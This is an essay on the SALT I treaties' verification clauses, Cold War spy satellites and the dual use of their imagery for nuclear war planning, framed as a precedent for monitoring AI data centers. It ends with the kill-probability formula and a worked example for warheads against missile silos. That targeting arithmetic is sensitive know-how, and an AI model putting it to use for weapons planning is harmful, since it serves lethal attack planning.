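# The SALT I Ban on Interfering with Spy Satellites and Its Use as a Precedent for Monitoring AI Data Centers

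## Spy satellites before 1972 and the agreements that came to rely on them

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements limiting their nuclear arms, the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Together they are called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. Under both agreements, each government would check on the other with its own spy satellites and other sensors instead of inspectors, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. Some people who want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) now propose the same arrangement for AI data centers, the buildings or campuses where companies train and run large AI models on specialized chips. The question is whether an arrangement that two enemies made for missiles would also work for data centers.

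Verification means judging from evidence whether another state is keeping an agreement. The 1972 texts call the sensors used for this "national technical means" (NTM). These are a state's own sensors, chiefly satellites and radars, which it uses to check a treaty without entering the other state's territory. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls the phrase a euphemism. By 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had been flying reconnaissance satellites for about a decade, and neither talked about them in public. They first used the satellites for intelligence, including the search for nuclear targets, and later for arms control.

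### Open Skies and the U-2

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, the United States first openly asked to photograph the Soviet Union from the air. President Dwight Eisenhower's *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) proposed that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments. Each would also let the other take unlimited aerial photographs of its territory and carry them home. Eisenhower presented the plan, soon called Open Skies, as a guard against surprise attack and a first step towards a wider system of inspection.

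Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the proposal at the buffet the same evening. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen (1955), in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the flights would fill in what the two intelligence services already partly knew, while leaving every weapon in place. Eisenhower then suggested to Marshal Georgy Zhukov that in the last war Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev both replied that this was true in time of war. Their answer was fair, since a bomber crew can find a missile base using the same photograph that reassures a government about it.

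Soviet leaders were willing to consider some foreign inspectors at fixed posts, but not aerial cameras over the interior. A week after the Geneva summit, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that Khrushchev had pressed him to accept a Soviet plan for inspectors at ports and airports, where they could spot armies moving forward. Eisenhower had offered to accept the Soviet plan if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev left without replying, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* therefore slightly overstates the Soviet position when it describes a settled policy of rejecting international inspections in any form.

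*From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) traces Soviet objections to aerial reconnaissance to the German attack of June 1941, which followed reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory, and to a wish to hide strategic weaknesses. Khrushchev called Open Skies an "espionage plot". Moscow also stood to gain much less from aerial photographs than Washington did. According to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had little trouble penetrating the American government and had caught most of the agents Washington sent to the Soviet Union.

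Eisenhower took the photographs anyway, using the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) U-2, a spy plane that cruised at 70,000 feet. The CIA sent it over Moscow and Leningrad on 4 July 1956, and flights continued intermittently for four years. Soviet radar tracked them from the start, but no Soviet fighter or missile could reach that high, and Soviet leaders had little wish to publicize this. On 1 May 1960, a surface-to-air missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. The US government claimed that a weather flight had strayed, but on 7 May Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive, along with most of the aircraft and its camera. Eisenhower refused to apologize, a summit in Paris collapsed over the incident, and he approved no more flights over the Soviet Union.

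The law was also against the U-2. The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognized each state's complete sovereignty over the air above its territory, and although the Soviet Union had not signed it, Moscow held firmly to the principle. Nobody had settled whether the principle applied in orbit. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had passed over the United States and other countries without permission in October 1957, and within days officials around Eisenhower saw that this might be a useful precedent. In Paris, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, complained to Khrushchev that Soviet satellites were passing over France without his permission. Khrushchev helped the American case by replying, according to Sislin and Caddell, that he objected only to craft with a man inside. Eisenhower described the reply in his notes as "most interesting."

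### Cameras in orbit

Three months later, on 19 August 1960, an Air Force plane caught in mid-air a capsule of exposed film dropped from a CORONA satellite. The one-day mission brought back more pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, as Richelson (2007) recounts in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*.

CORONA was a search camera. It covered huge areas at low resolution, which was enough to find a building, a submarine or an aircraft but often too little to learn much about it. GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, photographed a small number of places in enough detail for analysts to work out, for example, the range of a missile or the load of a bomber.

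In February 1960, Muszyński-Sulima writes, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) able to hit the United States as early as 1961. Satellite photographs soon led the agency to cut that estimate to between 10 and 25.

The United States also used signals intelligence, which is information gained by intercepting communications, radar emissions or other electronic signals. Its GRAB satellite, launched in June 1960 before CORONA had worked, picked up Soviet radar signals. Eisenhower was nervous enough about GRAB that he personally approved each use over Soviet territory. American ground stations around the Soviet border, along with ships and aircraft near the places where test warheads came down, collected telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Analysts could learn things about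 a missile's performance from telemetry that they could not learn from a picture of its silo.

The Soviet Union was less than two years behind. According to LePage's *Vostok*, the Soviet Zenit-2 was a version of the Vostok spacecraft with cameras in place of the cosmonaut, and the first to reach orbit was Kosmos 4, on 26 April 1962. A fault in its orientation system cut that mission short. In Orbital Focus's list, the first full success was Kosmos 7, launched on 28 July. The CIA's *History of Russian Photo-Reconnaissance Satellites Outlined* counts 81 satellites of this type launched by May 1970. Historians know much less about this program than about the American one because most of the Russian archives are still closed.

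### The Soviet campaign at the United Nations

In September 1962, six weeks after launching the spy satellite Kosmos 7, the Soviet Union asked the UN's outer space committee to condemn satellite spying. The eighth paragraph of its draft declaration of principles, dated 10 September and included in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962), called gathering intelligence on foreign states by satellite "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space".

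The Soviet draft objected to the spying itself, wherever the camera was, rather than to a violation of sovereignty. Its second paragraph made space free for all states to use and barred any of them from claiming it, so Moscow had already given up the sovereignty argument it had used against the U-2. The committee tried to work by consensus, without votes, and reached no agreement on this draft or any of its rivals. A legal subcommittee had also failed to reach agreement on it in Geneva that June.

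Moscow tried again in September 1963, when its ambassador sought wording to ban the use of satellites to collect intelligence, but it then dropped the demand. On 13 December 1963, the General Assembly adopted a declaration of space principles that kept most of the Soviet draft but left out the ban.

American officials had little evidence and could only guess why. The CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance*, dated 21 January 1964, described the Soviets as having "relaxed (but not abandoned)" the old demand. It gave two possible reasons, which were Moscow's experience with its own satellites and its lack of any feasible way to stop the American ones. The first guess had some support. By July 1963 the CIA's director was telling the secretary of state that the Soviets were photographing from orbit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies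 of Soviet Spysat Images*. A general ban would therefore have deprived Moscow of its own satellite photography as well.

Khrushchev talked about satellites much more freely in private than his diplomats did at the UN. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite photographs of airfields with planes visible on them, but that such pictures did not show what a plane was for or what a factory made. He went further in May 1964, telling the American journalist Drew Pearson that the United States could get what it wanted from satellites and that he would be "delighted" to meet President Lyndon Johnson and exchange photographs (quoted in Sislin and Caddell). He was bargaining for an end to American flights over Cuba, his ally.

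Washington did not take up the offer. At an interagency meeting on 17 June 1964, the CIA's representatives argued that "the tacit acceptance now prevailing" was satisfactory and that official disclosure might provoke a hostile reaction from Moscow (CIA, *Meeting on Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance Program and Capabilities*, 1964). The participants did ask the State Department to prepare for further overtures from Khrushchev, but he lost power that October.

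The State Department's draft *Political Aspects of Disclosure of Space Reconnaissance Capabilities* (1966) suggests that Soviet acceptance was real but limited. The Soviet Union had toned down its objections without withdrawing them. No Soviet newspaper had ever printed Khrushchev's remarks, and his successors had not repeated them even informally. The Russians still called the American satellites illegal espionage while running a major program of their own. Neither government had promised anything, but the Soviet Union had stopped trying to get the practice banned, and the United States was careful not to provoke it.

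That was the position when the SALT talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. When the third round ended on 18 December 1970, the Americans recorded an implied "understanding" that neither country would interfere with the other's national means of verification or change its usual building practices to hide things. The Americans believed the Soviets wanted to protect their own satellites. The signed text followed seventeen months later, more than eight years after Moscow had stopped seeking a ban on spy satellites at the United Nations, and largely formalized what both countries were already doing.

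### What the 1972 agreements limited

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming warheads. Supporters of limits on these systems argued that defenses feed the arms race, because if one side builds them, the other builds more missiles to get through. The ABM Treaty therefore banned any defense of a whole national territory. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes the treaty's strict conditions on radars and its ban on systems based at sea, in the air or in space. The treaty also banned mobile systems on land.

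The Interim Agreement was to run for five years. It barred both countries from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers and capped the number of missile launchers on submarines.

Most of what the two agreements limited was large and fixed in place. A missile silo is a deep shaft with a heavy lid. Building one takes months of earthmoving and adds roads and fences to land that was empty in the previous season's photographs. The radars that guide a missile defense are the size of large buildings and take years to finish, so an attempt to build a nationwide shield would be visible long before the shield worked. Submarines move, but they are built in a handful of shipyards. In 1968 American analysts wrote without qualification that no new ICBM complexes had appeared in the Soviet Union during the past year. They could conclude this only because they trusted CORONA to have photographed any new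 ones.

A study attached to the CIA memorandum of January 1964 noted that satellites now gave the United States, without anyone's consent, the "open skies" coverage that Eisenhower had proposed in 1955. The study said that photography could track strategic weapons through testing, production and deployment, though it still called for other sources as well.

Satellite photographs could not verify some other proposed limits. American planners wanted to restrict "throw weight", the load that a missile can carry, but an officer who followed their work in 1969 noted that nobody had explained how to verify it. Multiple warheads were even harder to verify. One missile could now carry several, each aimed at a different target, and a photograph of the silo shows only the lid. The planners considered banning tests that release several objects in space. But American spy satellites also released several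 film capsules, and Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, reported that his staff could find no definition that reliably distinguished the two. The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Verification was only part of the reason. Burr shows that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had argued that a ban on multiple warheads would weaken America's ability to strike back.

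Funding for the satellites also came to depend on the treaty. In the spring of 1969, the Nixon administration canceled HEXAGON, the planned successor to CORONA, to save money. CIA officials objected that the American proposals for SALT all relied on the wide-area photographs HEXAGON would take, and President Richard Nixon reversed the decision. The budget office tried to cancel the program again that November and failed for the same reason.

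In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, circulated a top-secret proposal for an open satellite system used only to verify arms agreements, so that neither country would have to expose its secret one. His colleagues rejected it, and verification continued to depend on spy satellites. Some of the people who ran them were uneasy about this. The Space Review quotes an NRO officer on the need to "temper the optimism" of the American negotiating team about what the satellites could see. The public could not judge this for itself because, as Richelson notes, Washington kept even the satellites' existence classified until 1978, six years after signing a treaty that depended on them.

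## What the 1972 clauses allow and forbid

Each of the two agreements has one short article on verification, Article XII in the ABM Treaty and Article V in the Interim Agreement. Some secondary accounts cite an Article XV of the Interim Agreement, but that agreement has only eight articles. Robert Perry, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the American government, points out in *The Faces of Verification* (1977) that the two articles are identical apart from the name of the agreement. He wrote a second study that year, the top-secret *Breakout Warning*, for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the government released both in 2025.

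Each article has three paragraphs, none of which uses the word "satellite." Paragraph 1 requires each government to use its own national technical means (NTM) to check the other's compliance, in keeping with international law. Paragraph 2 forbids interfering with the other government's NTM, and paragraph 3 forbids deliberate concealment.

In August 1968 the US National Security Council accepted that satellites and other national means would be the main check, but it wanted negotiators to seek inspections wherever those means left doubt. The Soviets refused in 1970. According to Perry, they would discuss only a clause that let one government request a visit and the other decline. Verification therefore depended entirely on the three paragraphs.

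### Which sensors count

Under paragraph 1, each party "shall use" NTM. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, summarizes this by saying that the parties were "entitled" to use NTM. That describes the effect fairly, since a government that has agreed that its rival shall use spy satellites is in a weak position to complain about it. But it doesn't match the wording, because the article never states that either country has a right to photograph the other.

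Paragraph 1 covers whatever NTM a government has "at its disposal", so it doesn't limit better sensors. The Soviet Union first proposed the idea in November 1961, for a ban on nuclear tests, using the phrase "existing national technical means". Perry wonders whether Moscow hoped to freeze satellite cameras at their 1961 quality. The word "existing" was gone by 1972, which suited the Americans, who were replacing CORONA with HEXAGON, a satellite that carried four film capsules instead of two. In October 1969 Captain John Meceda, who followed the American preparations on behalf of the NRO, had warned that if either side could challenge such a change, the Soviets would challenge the first HEXAGON. The signed wording gave Moscow no obvious basis for such a challenge.

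The word "technical" came from the Soviet side. Perry reads it as excluding "classical espionage", which he notes both countries practiced anyway. On his reading, paragraph 2 protects a camera in orbit but not an agent inside a missile factory. The agreements don't mention espionage, so this is his inference, but Soviet negotiators had told the Americans much the same thing in 1970.

No list of permitted sensors exists. The closest is an agreed statement about radars, printed with the published text of the Interim Agreement. The two governments promised not to deploy phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, above a certain power because they could guide a missile defense. They made exceptions for radars that track objects in space and for radars used as NTM, so they clearly considered some radars to be NTM. The best evidence that satellites also counted comes from the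 American side. In an unclassified letter of 10 June 1972 recommending the agreements to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) gave one example of what paragraph 2 would prohibit, interference with "a satellite in orbit used for verification of the Treaty".

It is less certain that the clauses cover signals intelligence. American officials meant to use it for verification. According to The Space Review, an NRO contractor, Electromagnetic Systems Laboratories, studied in November 1970 what intercept satellites could add to photographs. Its analysts expected cameras to spot the construction of new missile-defense sites first. Intercept satellites would then pick up the new radars at those sites, and would be better than cameras at detecting when the Soviets operated a radar in a new way. An intercept satellite is a "technical means" under any ordinary meaning of the words, but neither government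 put in writing that the term covers it.

American listening posts in other countries were less securely protected. "National" could suggest equipment on a state's own territory or in space, while "at its disposal" suggests anything the state can use, wherever it is. A post operating in Turkey with Turkey's consent, for example, would not intrude on any country's territory. But the host country was not a party to the agreements, and the Soviet Union had made no commitments to it under them. Major Harold Coyle, the NRO officer assigned to the talks, was still worried about these stations two months before the signing.

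### International law and the U-2

According to Perry, the phrase "generally recognized principles of international law" also came from the Soviets, while the Americans proposed the promise of non-interference. Paragraph 2 ties that promise to the Soviet condition by protecting only NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 1", so a sensor that breaks international law loses its protection.

In 1970 the Soviet negotiators explained informally that national means did not include espionage. Their example of espionage was the U-2 flight by Powers in 1960, which they contrasted with observation from space. The Americans did not ask why one was espionage and the other was not, which Perry attributes to "the sleeping dogs principle".

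One possible reason the Soviets treated the U-2, but not satellites, as espionage is that the U-2 flew through Soviet airspace. Another is that it took sharper pictures. Perry called the second explanation the obvious one, though not necessarily the right one. It would have made trouble for the Americans, because by that standard their GAMBIT satellites would also have counted as espionage, which the Soviets had not realized. The camera on Powers's U-2 could resolve details of about 70 centimeters from 25,000 meters. By 1970, GAMBIT satellites were returning pictures of roughly that quality from 140 kilometers, while Soviet satellites apparently managed only 1.75 to 2 meters.

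The airspace explanation is much stronger legally, because a state's sovereignty over its airspace did not extend to orbit, and no legal principle depended on how sharp a photograph was. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made space free for all states to use in accordance with international law. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk* describes both superpowers as interpreting the treaty to permit satellites for verification and early warning, but not for aggression.

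Perry worried more about what Moscow might announce than about what a court would decide. The Soviets could declare high-resolution satellites to be espionage devices, and therefore not covered by paragraph 2, while insisting that they still honored the agreements. Perry thought the United States would not necessarily abandon the agreements in response. The Soviets had not tried this, but nothing in the text of the agreements would have settled the dispute.

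### The statement Moscow would not let pass in silence

American officials saw this weakness before they signed. They planned to read into the negotiating record a statement that paragraph 1 "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures" in the use of NTM. The Soviet delegation had agreed not to reply, which would have let the Americans argue later that the Soviets had heard their interpretation and raised no objection.

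On 2 February 1972 the Soviets changed their minds. They said that if the Americans introduced the statement, the Soviet side would respond that Article XII was adequate and needed no interpretation. Although the Soviets did not dispute the American interpretation, the exchange would have left a record of them declining to endorse it, which was arguably worse than no record.

The American agencies disagreed about whether to state formally that current practices were legal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted both governments to agree on such a statement. The Office of the Secretary of Defense would have accepted a formal American one. The State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted no formal statement. Coyle summarized the dispute in March and recorded speculation that, without a statement, the Soviet Union might one day be able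 to "challenge satellites or third country ground stations".

No such statement appears among the agreed and unilateral statements published with the agreements. The State Department still told Nixon in nearly the same words, in its letter of 10 June, that paragraph 1 did not require changes from current operating practices and procedures. The letter showed how the American government understood the treaty, but it could not bind the Soviet Union. James Schlesinger, as secretary of defense, later made the general point to a senator who was accusing the Soviets of a violation. He said the Americans could say that the Soviets had violated an American interpretation of an American statement, but "I am not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets."

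Coyle's worry was reasonable, but the agencies that opposed a statement also had a case. The satellites were flying undisturbed, and asking the Soviets to agree that this was legal gave them a chance to refuse or to ask for something in return.

### What counts as interference

The demand for a written promise grew after a scare in late 1970. In October the Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon using Kosmos 373, 374 and 375. The next month a rocket failure left a new American missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit. News of both events leaked, and the French press reported that somebody had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO had no sign of interference, but people at NATO began to worry that the SALT agreement might not include a specific clause against it. The NRO complained that people were discussing its satellites in an international forum.

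Paragraph 2, the clause that NATO wanted, does not define "interfere". Shooting down a satellite obviously qualifies, and jamming its radio link or blinding its camera would seem to. The paragraph forbids only acts against the other side's NTM, so it does not stop a government from building an anti-satellite weapon or testing it on its own target in orbit. The Soviet tests of 1970 would have been lawful under the article if it had already been in force, provided that they harmed no American satellite.

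Koplow (2014), in *An Inference about Interference*, argues that treaties banning interference with national technical means of verification (NTM) already make it illegal to test a weapon that scatters debris in orbit. Space is now so crowded, he reasons, that the debris will eventually interfere with some country's NTM satellite. He expects most readers to find this argument surprising. The wording of Article XII partly supports him, because paragraph 3 forbids only "deliberate" concealment, while paragraph 2, which bans interference, does not include that word. But the Department of State's 1972 letter described the article as prohibiting "intentional interference". That phrase evidently referred to trying to stop a satellite from working, not to creating debris that might hit one years later.

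A more important uncertainty is whether the clauses fully protect satellites that do several jobs. Paragraph 1 begins "For the purpose of providing assurance of compliance", and paragraph 2 protects only NTM that operate in accordance with paragraph 1. A strict reading would protect a satellite while it photographs missile silos but not while it photographs an air base, which neither agreement limited.

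If a second purpose canceled a satellite's protection, the article would have covered none of the American spy satellites in orbit on the day of the signing, because all of them had other purposes. Perry reports that in more than fifteen years of satellite reconnaissance the United States had never designed a system explicitly to verify a treaty. Coyle wrote in October 1972 that American collection would focus on threats to the United States "whether covered by treaty or not". The Department of State's example also suggests that a second purpose was allowed, since it referred to a satellite "used for verification" without adding that verification had to be its only use.

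The strict reading is stronger in one narrow case. Suppose a government jams a satellite only as it passes over an air base and leaves it alone over the government's missile fields. The satellite can still verify everything the agreements limit, so the government could cite paragraph 2's reference to paragraph 1 to argue that it hasn't interfered with verification. But the drafters explicitly limited paragraph 3 to concealment that impedes verification of compliance, and they could have limited paragraph 2 in the same way. Instead, they prohibited interference with the satellite itself. That favors protecting it along its whole orbit, though a lawyer could argue either side.

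Either government could take such questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, the US-Soviet body that the ABM Treaty set up to consider questions about compliance. The commission had no power to impose an answer.

### What each side could still hide

Paragraph 3 forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The ban covers only what the agreements limit. SALT I did not restrict tanks or bombers, so either government could put a roof over a factory that made them. In principle, a government could also hide a missile silo by accident without violating the paragraph, since it forbids only deliberate measures.

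A second sentence exempts current practices in "construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul". This exemption dates back to the unwritten understanding of December 1970, which ruled out only concealment that departed from established ways of building. A shipyard that already assembled submarines under a roof in 1972 could go on doing so, and satellites would first see each submarine when it came out. The exemption would not cover a new roof over a dock that had been open to the sky.

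The Americans apparently feared this. On 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, their delegation made a statement under the heading "Covered Facilities", emphasizing the importance of Article V for "fitting out or berthing submarines", the stages at which a submarine is in the water and a satellite can count it. The Interim Agreement capped submarine launchers, so hiding submarines at those stages would have made the cap very hard to check. The National Academies' reprint of the agreement and its accompanying statements lists this one as unilateral and gives no Soviet reply.

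The exemption also doesn't list the practices it covers. To show that a roof or a camouflage net was new, a government needed evidence of the other side's practices in May 1972, which would usually be a classified photograph.

Neither article mentions telemetry, although in October 1969 the American group working on verification had wanted a better definition for a ban on suppressing it. The articles therefore leave unclear whether encrypting telemetry, or sending none, counts as concealment. Major General Lew Allen, who by then ran the NRO's West Coast office, worried about a missile-defense interceptor disguised as an ordinary anti-aircraft missile. He wrote in August 1972 that the Soviets could test it without telemetry and the United States would have "no opportunity to protest", because the Soviets often sent none when they tested ordinary anti-aircraft missiles.

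### Protecting satellites that nobody admitted having

The vague phrase "national technical means" let both governments protect their spy satellites without admitting that they had any. Neither officially acknowledged such satellites in 1972, and an article listing the protected ones would have forced them to. The phrase also left each government unsure which of the other's satellites were used for verification, so the safest course was to leave all of them alone.

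The Soviets used the phrase in the same way. In the spring of 1972, the Americans named both countries' missile-defense test ranges in a statement and asked the Soviets to confirm it. The Soviet delegation replied on 5 May that there was a common understanding of what the ranges were, and that "national means permitted identifying current test ranges". The delegation meant that the Soviet Union could observe the American ranges itself, though it did not mention cameras.

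In a rejected 1969 proposal, NASA argued that an open verification satellite would keep the secret satellites secret and give the United States public grounds for challenging a violation it had first discovered covertly. The Joint Chiefs had already objected in 1968 that using satellite photographs as the only evidence for an accusation would compromise the whole American collection system. An open satellite used only for verification would also have met even the strictest reading of paragraph 1. But it would have meant paying for another satellite, and officials who already had better pictures had little reason to want it.

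After the agreements were signed, the Nixon administration had to explain to Congress how it would know if the Soviets cheated. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) recounts that on 8 June 1972 the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, recommended acknowledging the satellites. Laird noted that their existence was widely known and argued that admitting it would make the government's assurances credible. Kissinger's aides advised against it the next day, and within days Kissinger decided to keep silent. The Department of State's letter, which used a satellite in orbit as an example, is dated in the middle of this debate. Readers almost certainly understood that the United States had such a satellite, although the letter did not say so.

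Some of Laird's own officials disagreed with him. *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, a top-secret 1972 paper by Tucker, McLucas and colleagues, argued that admitting that the satellites existed would win no votes, because everyone involved in ratification already knew or assumed that they did. An official announcement might also force the Soviets to react, since Soviet leaders could tolerate being photographed more easily if their generals, security services and allies were not asking them about it. They also doubted that the government could admit only that the satellites existed, since journalists and members of Congress would want to know how good the cameras were. If the Soviets found out, they would know the cameras' weaknesses and might be tempted to exploit them to cheat.

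Officials were advised to answer questions by saying that the United States had several means of verification and did not discuss them. Despite this secrecy, Congress approved the Interim Agreement on 30 September 1972.

Secrecy about the satellites made the agreements harder to defend. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, complained to Kissinger in August 1974 that officials facing questions about arms control had to either break the security rules or appear unresponsive, and he asked for a presidential decision. Schlesinger wrote the next day that there was little to gain from disclosure and much to lose, and the policy stayed in place. By 1978 President Jimmy Carter was negotiating a second SALT agreement and needed public support for it. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and the head of the arms control agency, Paul Warnke, pressed him to acknowledge the satellites.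 Warnke had hinted at them in October 1967, when as a Pentagon official he publicly suggested relying on America's "own unilateral capability" instead of inspectors. Warren Christopher, Vance's deputy, described the audience for the acknowledgment as people who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating".

In a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October 1978, Carter acknowledged only that the United States had photographic reconnaissance satellites. Three days earlier, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978), a memorandum to its staff, had warned that the agency's existence was still secret and that the speech would lift no other security restriction. The United States did not admit to collecting signals intelligence from space until 1996.

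The fears of 1972 turned out to be exaggerated, at least by 1978. Two weeks after the speech, the State Department surveyed reactions in Congress, the Soviet Union, allied countries and the United Nations and found none of the harm that opponents had predicted. But according to an intelligence memorandum from that November that Richelson cites, the speech had not relieved public doubts about SALT, as the agency had predicted. Tucker and colleagues had been right about this in 1972. Telling people that satellites existed did little to persuade them, because most who cared already believed it. They wanted to know whether the satellites could detect cheating, and showing that would have required details or photographs. Some officials had argued in 1978 for releasing photographs along with the admission. The State Department supported the idea at first but then decided that it needed more study.

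Secrecy about the spy satellites did political damage, mostly because it hid what they could do. Admitting that they existed undid very little of that damage.

### Did the clauses make spying from orbit lawful?

People often say that SALT I legitimized spy satellites. This could mean that the two governments recognized reconnaissance from orbit as lawful, or only that they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites while the agreements lasted.

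There is evidence that the two governments recognized satellite reconnaissance as lawful. Paragraph 1 requires each government to use its NTM in a manner consistent with international law, which makes sense only if there is a lawful way to use them. In 1960 a writer in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* called collecting intelligence by satellite unlawful. A government that still held that view could not consistently have agreed to paragraph 1. Tucker and colleagues thought the SALT discussions and language implied that overhead reconnaissance was accepted as legal, and that the agreements reinforced an acceptance that had grown over ten years of flights.

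The lawyer Nandasiri Jasentuliyana went further, according to Bourbonniere (2005), arguing that treaties on NTM narrowed the right of self-defense, so that a state could not justify attacking a protected military satellite under Article 51 of the UN Charter. This would rule out an attack that a state might badly want to make in wartime to blind its enemy. But even on this view, the protection comes from the bilateral agreements, so it would cover only the satellites they covered and would presumably end when they did.

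The case for a limited promise is stronger. The reference to international law sets a condition that national technical means (NTM) must meet, and neither government declared that satellites met it. The Joint Chiefs sought such a declaration and did not get one. The Pentagon's experts also did not believe that the treaty had made satellite reconnaissance lawful. Tucker and colleagues feared that if Washington admitted to having the satellites, other countries might campaign to have them declared illegal. Because the United States had accepted the Soviet condition about international law, a successful campaign could have removed the satellites' protection under the treaty.

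The promise was also temporary and bound only two states. The Interim Agreement was to last five years, and either government could leave either agreement on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Tucker and colleagues listed non-interference among the benefits that would last "as long as the treaty is in force". They also thought the Soviets might develop anti-satellite weapons and keep them ready in case the treaty ended. Krepon describes the 1972 accords as the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites, and calls such protections binding legal obligations. The accords did not bind other countries, such as China and France.

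"Legitimized" is therefore accurate only in a limited sense. After 1972 Moscow could hardly go back to claiming, as it had ten years earlier, that all intelligence gathering from orbit was illegitimate, because it had agreed in writing that each country would use such means to check on the other. That concession would be awkward to take back even if the agreements lapsed. But it covered only verification. The two governments left unsettled whether a satellite could lawfully collect everything else it saw on the same pass, and in practice they tacitly agreed not to raise the question.

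## How the same satellites served verification and nuclear targeting

Much of what American satellites photographed while checking the SALT I agreements also went into plans for nuclear war. The NRO relied on HEXAGON satellites to search for new Soviet missile silos, and in March 1973, nine months after the signing, it launched the first HEXAGON to carry a mapping camera. An official history, *HEXAGON (KH-9) Mapping Camera Program and Evolution* (Burnett, 1982), reports that the camera covered 728 "Category I" items of missile target data on that mission. The Defense Mapping Agency used the camera's images for war planning, according to the National Museum of the United States Air Force's *HEXAGON*.

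The older CORONA satellites had also served both purposes. The CIA's *About CORONA* credits them with making SALT verifiable and with giving the Defense Department its most accurate maps yet of territory it could not enter.

### From one missile field to two lists

In the late 1960s, photo-interpreters would probably have first spotted the digging of silos for a new Soviet ICBM field on CORONA film. In 1961, that film could not show anything smaller than 10 to 15 feet. According to the National Reconnaissance Office, planners demanded sharper pictures for their estimates of Soviet weapons and for "target identifications", and GAMBIT was developed in response.

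A GAMBIT satellite therefore photographed the field next, and its close-ups let analysts measure the silos, compare them with known types and see how far construction had got. To learn about the missile itself, they needed telemetry from test flights, which could take place thousands of kilometers away. The Space Review reports that the RHYOLITE satellite, launched in June 1970, intercepted telemetry, while smaller satellites in low orbits recorded the technical characteristics of Soviet missile-defense radars. Perry pointed out in 1977 that the Soviets could counter interception by encrypting their signals, jamming the receivers or keeping their radars quiet, and he thought much signals intelligence was of doubtful worth without photographs to confirm it.

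Analysts could use this one file to draw up a list for verification and another for targeting. The verification list was short. According to Perry, verification is technically concerned only with the "numbers and status" of the weapons a treaty limits. For the Interim Agreement, analysts had to determine how many silos there were, what type they were, and whether the Soviets had started new ones or enlarged old ones by more than the agreed 15 percent. They needed to know a silo's position only precisely enough to avoid counting it twice. Perry judged that the satellites of 1960 and 1961, which could distinguish objects about six meters across, had already established how many ICBMs the Soviets had, where they were and roughly how ready they were.

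For the war plan, planners also needed coordinates exact enough for a missile fired from another continent, an estimate of how much blast each silo could withstand, and the radars, interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles an attack would meet on the way. The missile-defense radars and interceptors belonged on the verification list as well, because the ABM Treaty limited them.

The Space Review's *Mapping the dark side of the world (part 2)* describes how the dozens of new sites found by each CORONA mission entered the war plan. Specialists tied each site to existing survey data and added it to the Bombing Encyclopedia, the American catalog of potential targets. They then used CORONA film to chart routes in and out for bomber crews. After the Soviet Union exploded a 58-megaton bomb in October 1961, American planners also wanted to measure the exact distances between targets, which no arms treaty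 required, so that they could tell which targets needed more than one bomb and which could share one.

### How much a location error matters

The standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys its target is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the target. It grows with the power of the warhead and shrinks with the hardness of the target. C is the circular error, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If R equals C, the warhead has an even chance of destroying the target.

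The formula assumes that shots scatter around the target in a bell curve, equally in every direction. The share of shots that land farther than some distance r from the target is then exp(−r²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. Half the shots land farther away than C, so exp(−C²/2σ²) equals 0.5. Raising both sides to the power (R/C)² gives the share that land outside R, and subtracting that from 1 gives P. The formula also assumes that the warhead works and destroys any target inside R and none outside it.

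Accuracy matters more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with about the cube root of a warhead's yield. Halving C therefore has about the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

If a hypothetical missile has a circular error of 200 meters and a lethal radius of 300 meters against a silo, the ratio is 1.5, its square is 2.25, and P is about 0.79. This assumes that the planners know exactly where the silo is, because even a perfectly accurate missile will miss if their coordinates are wrong.

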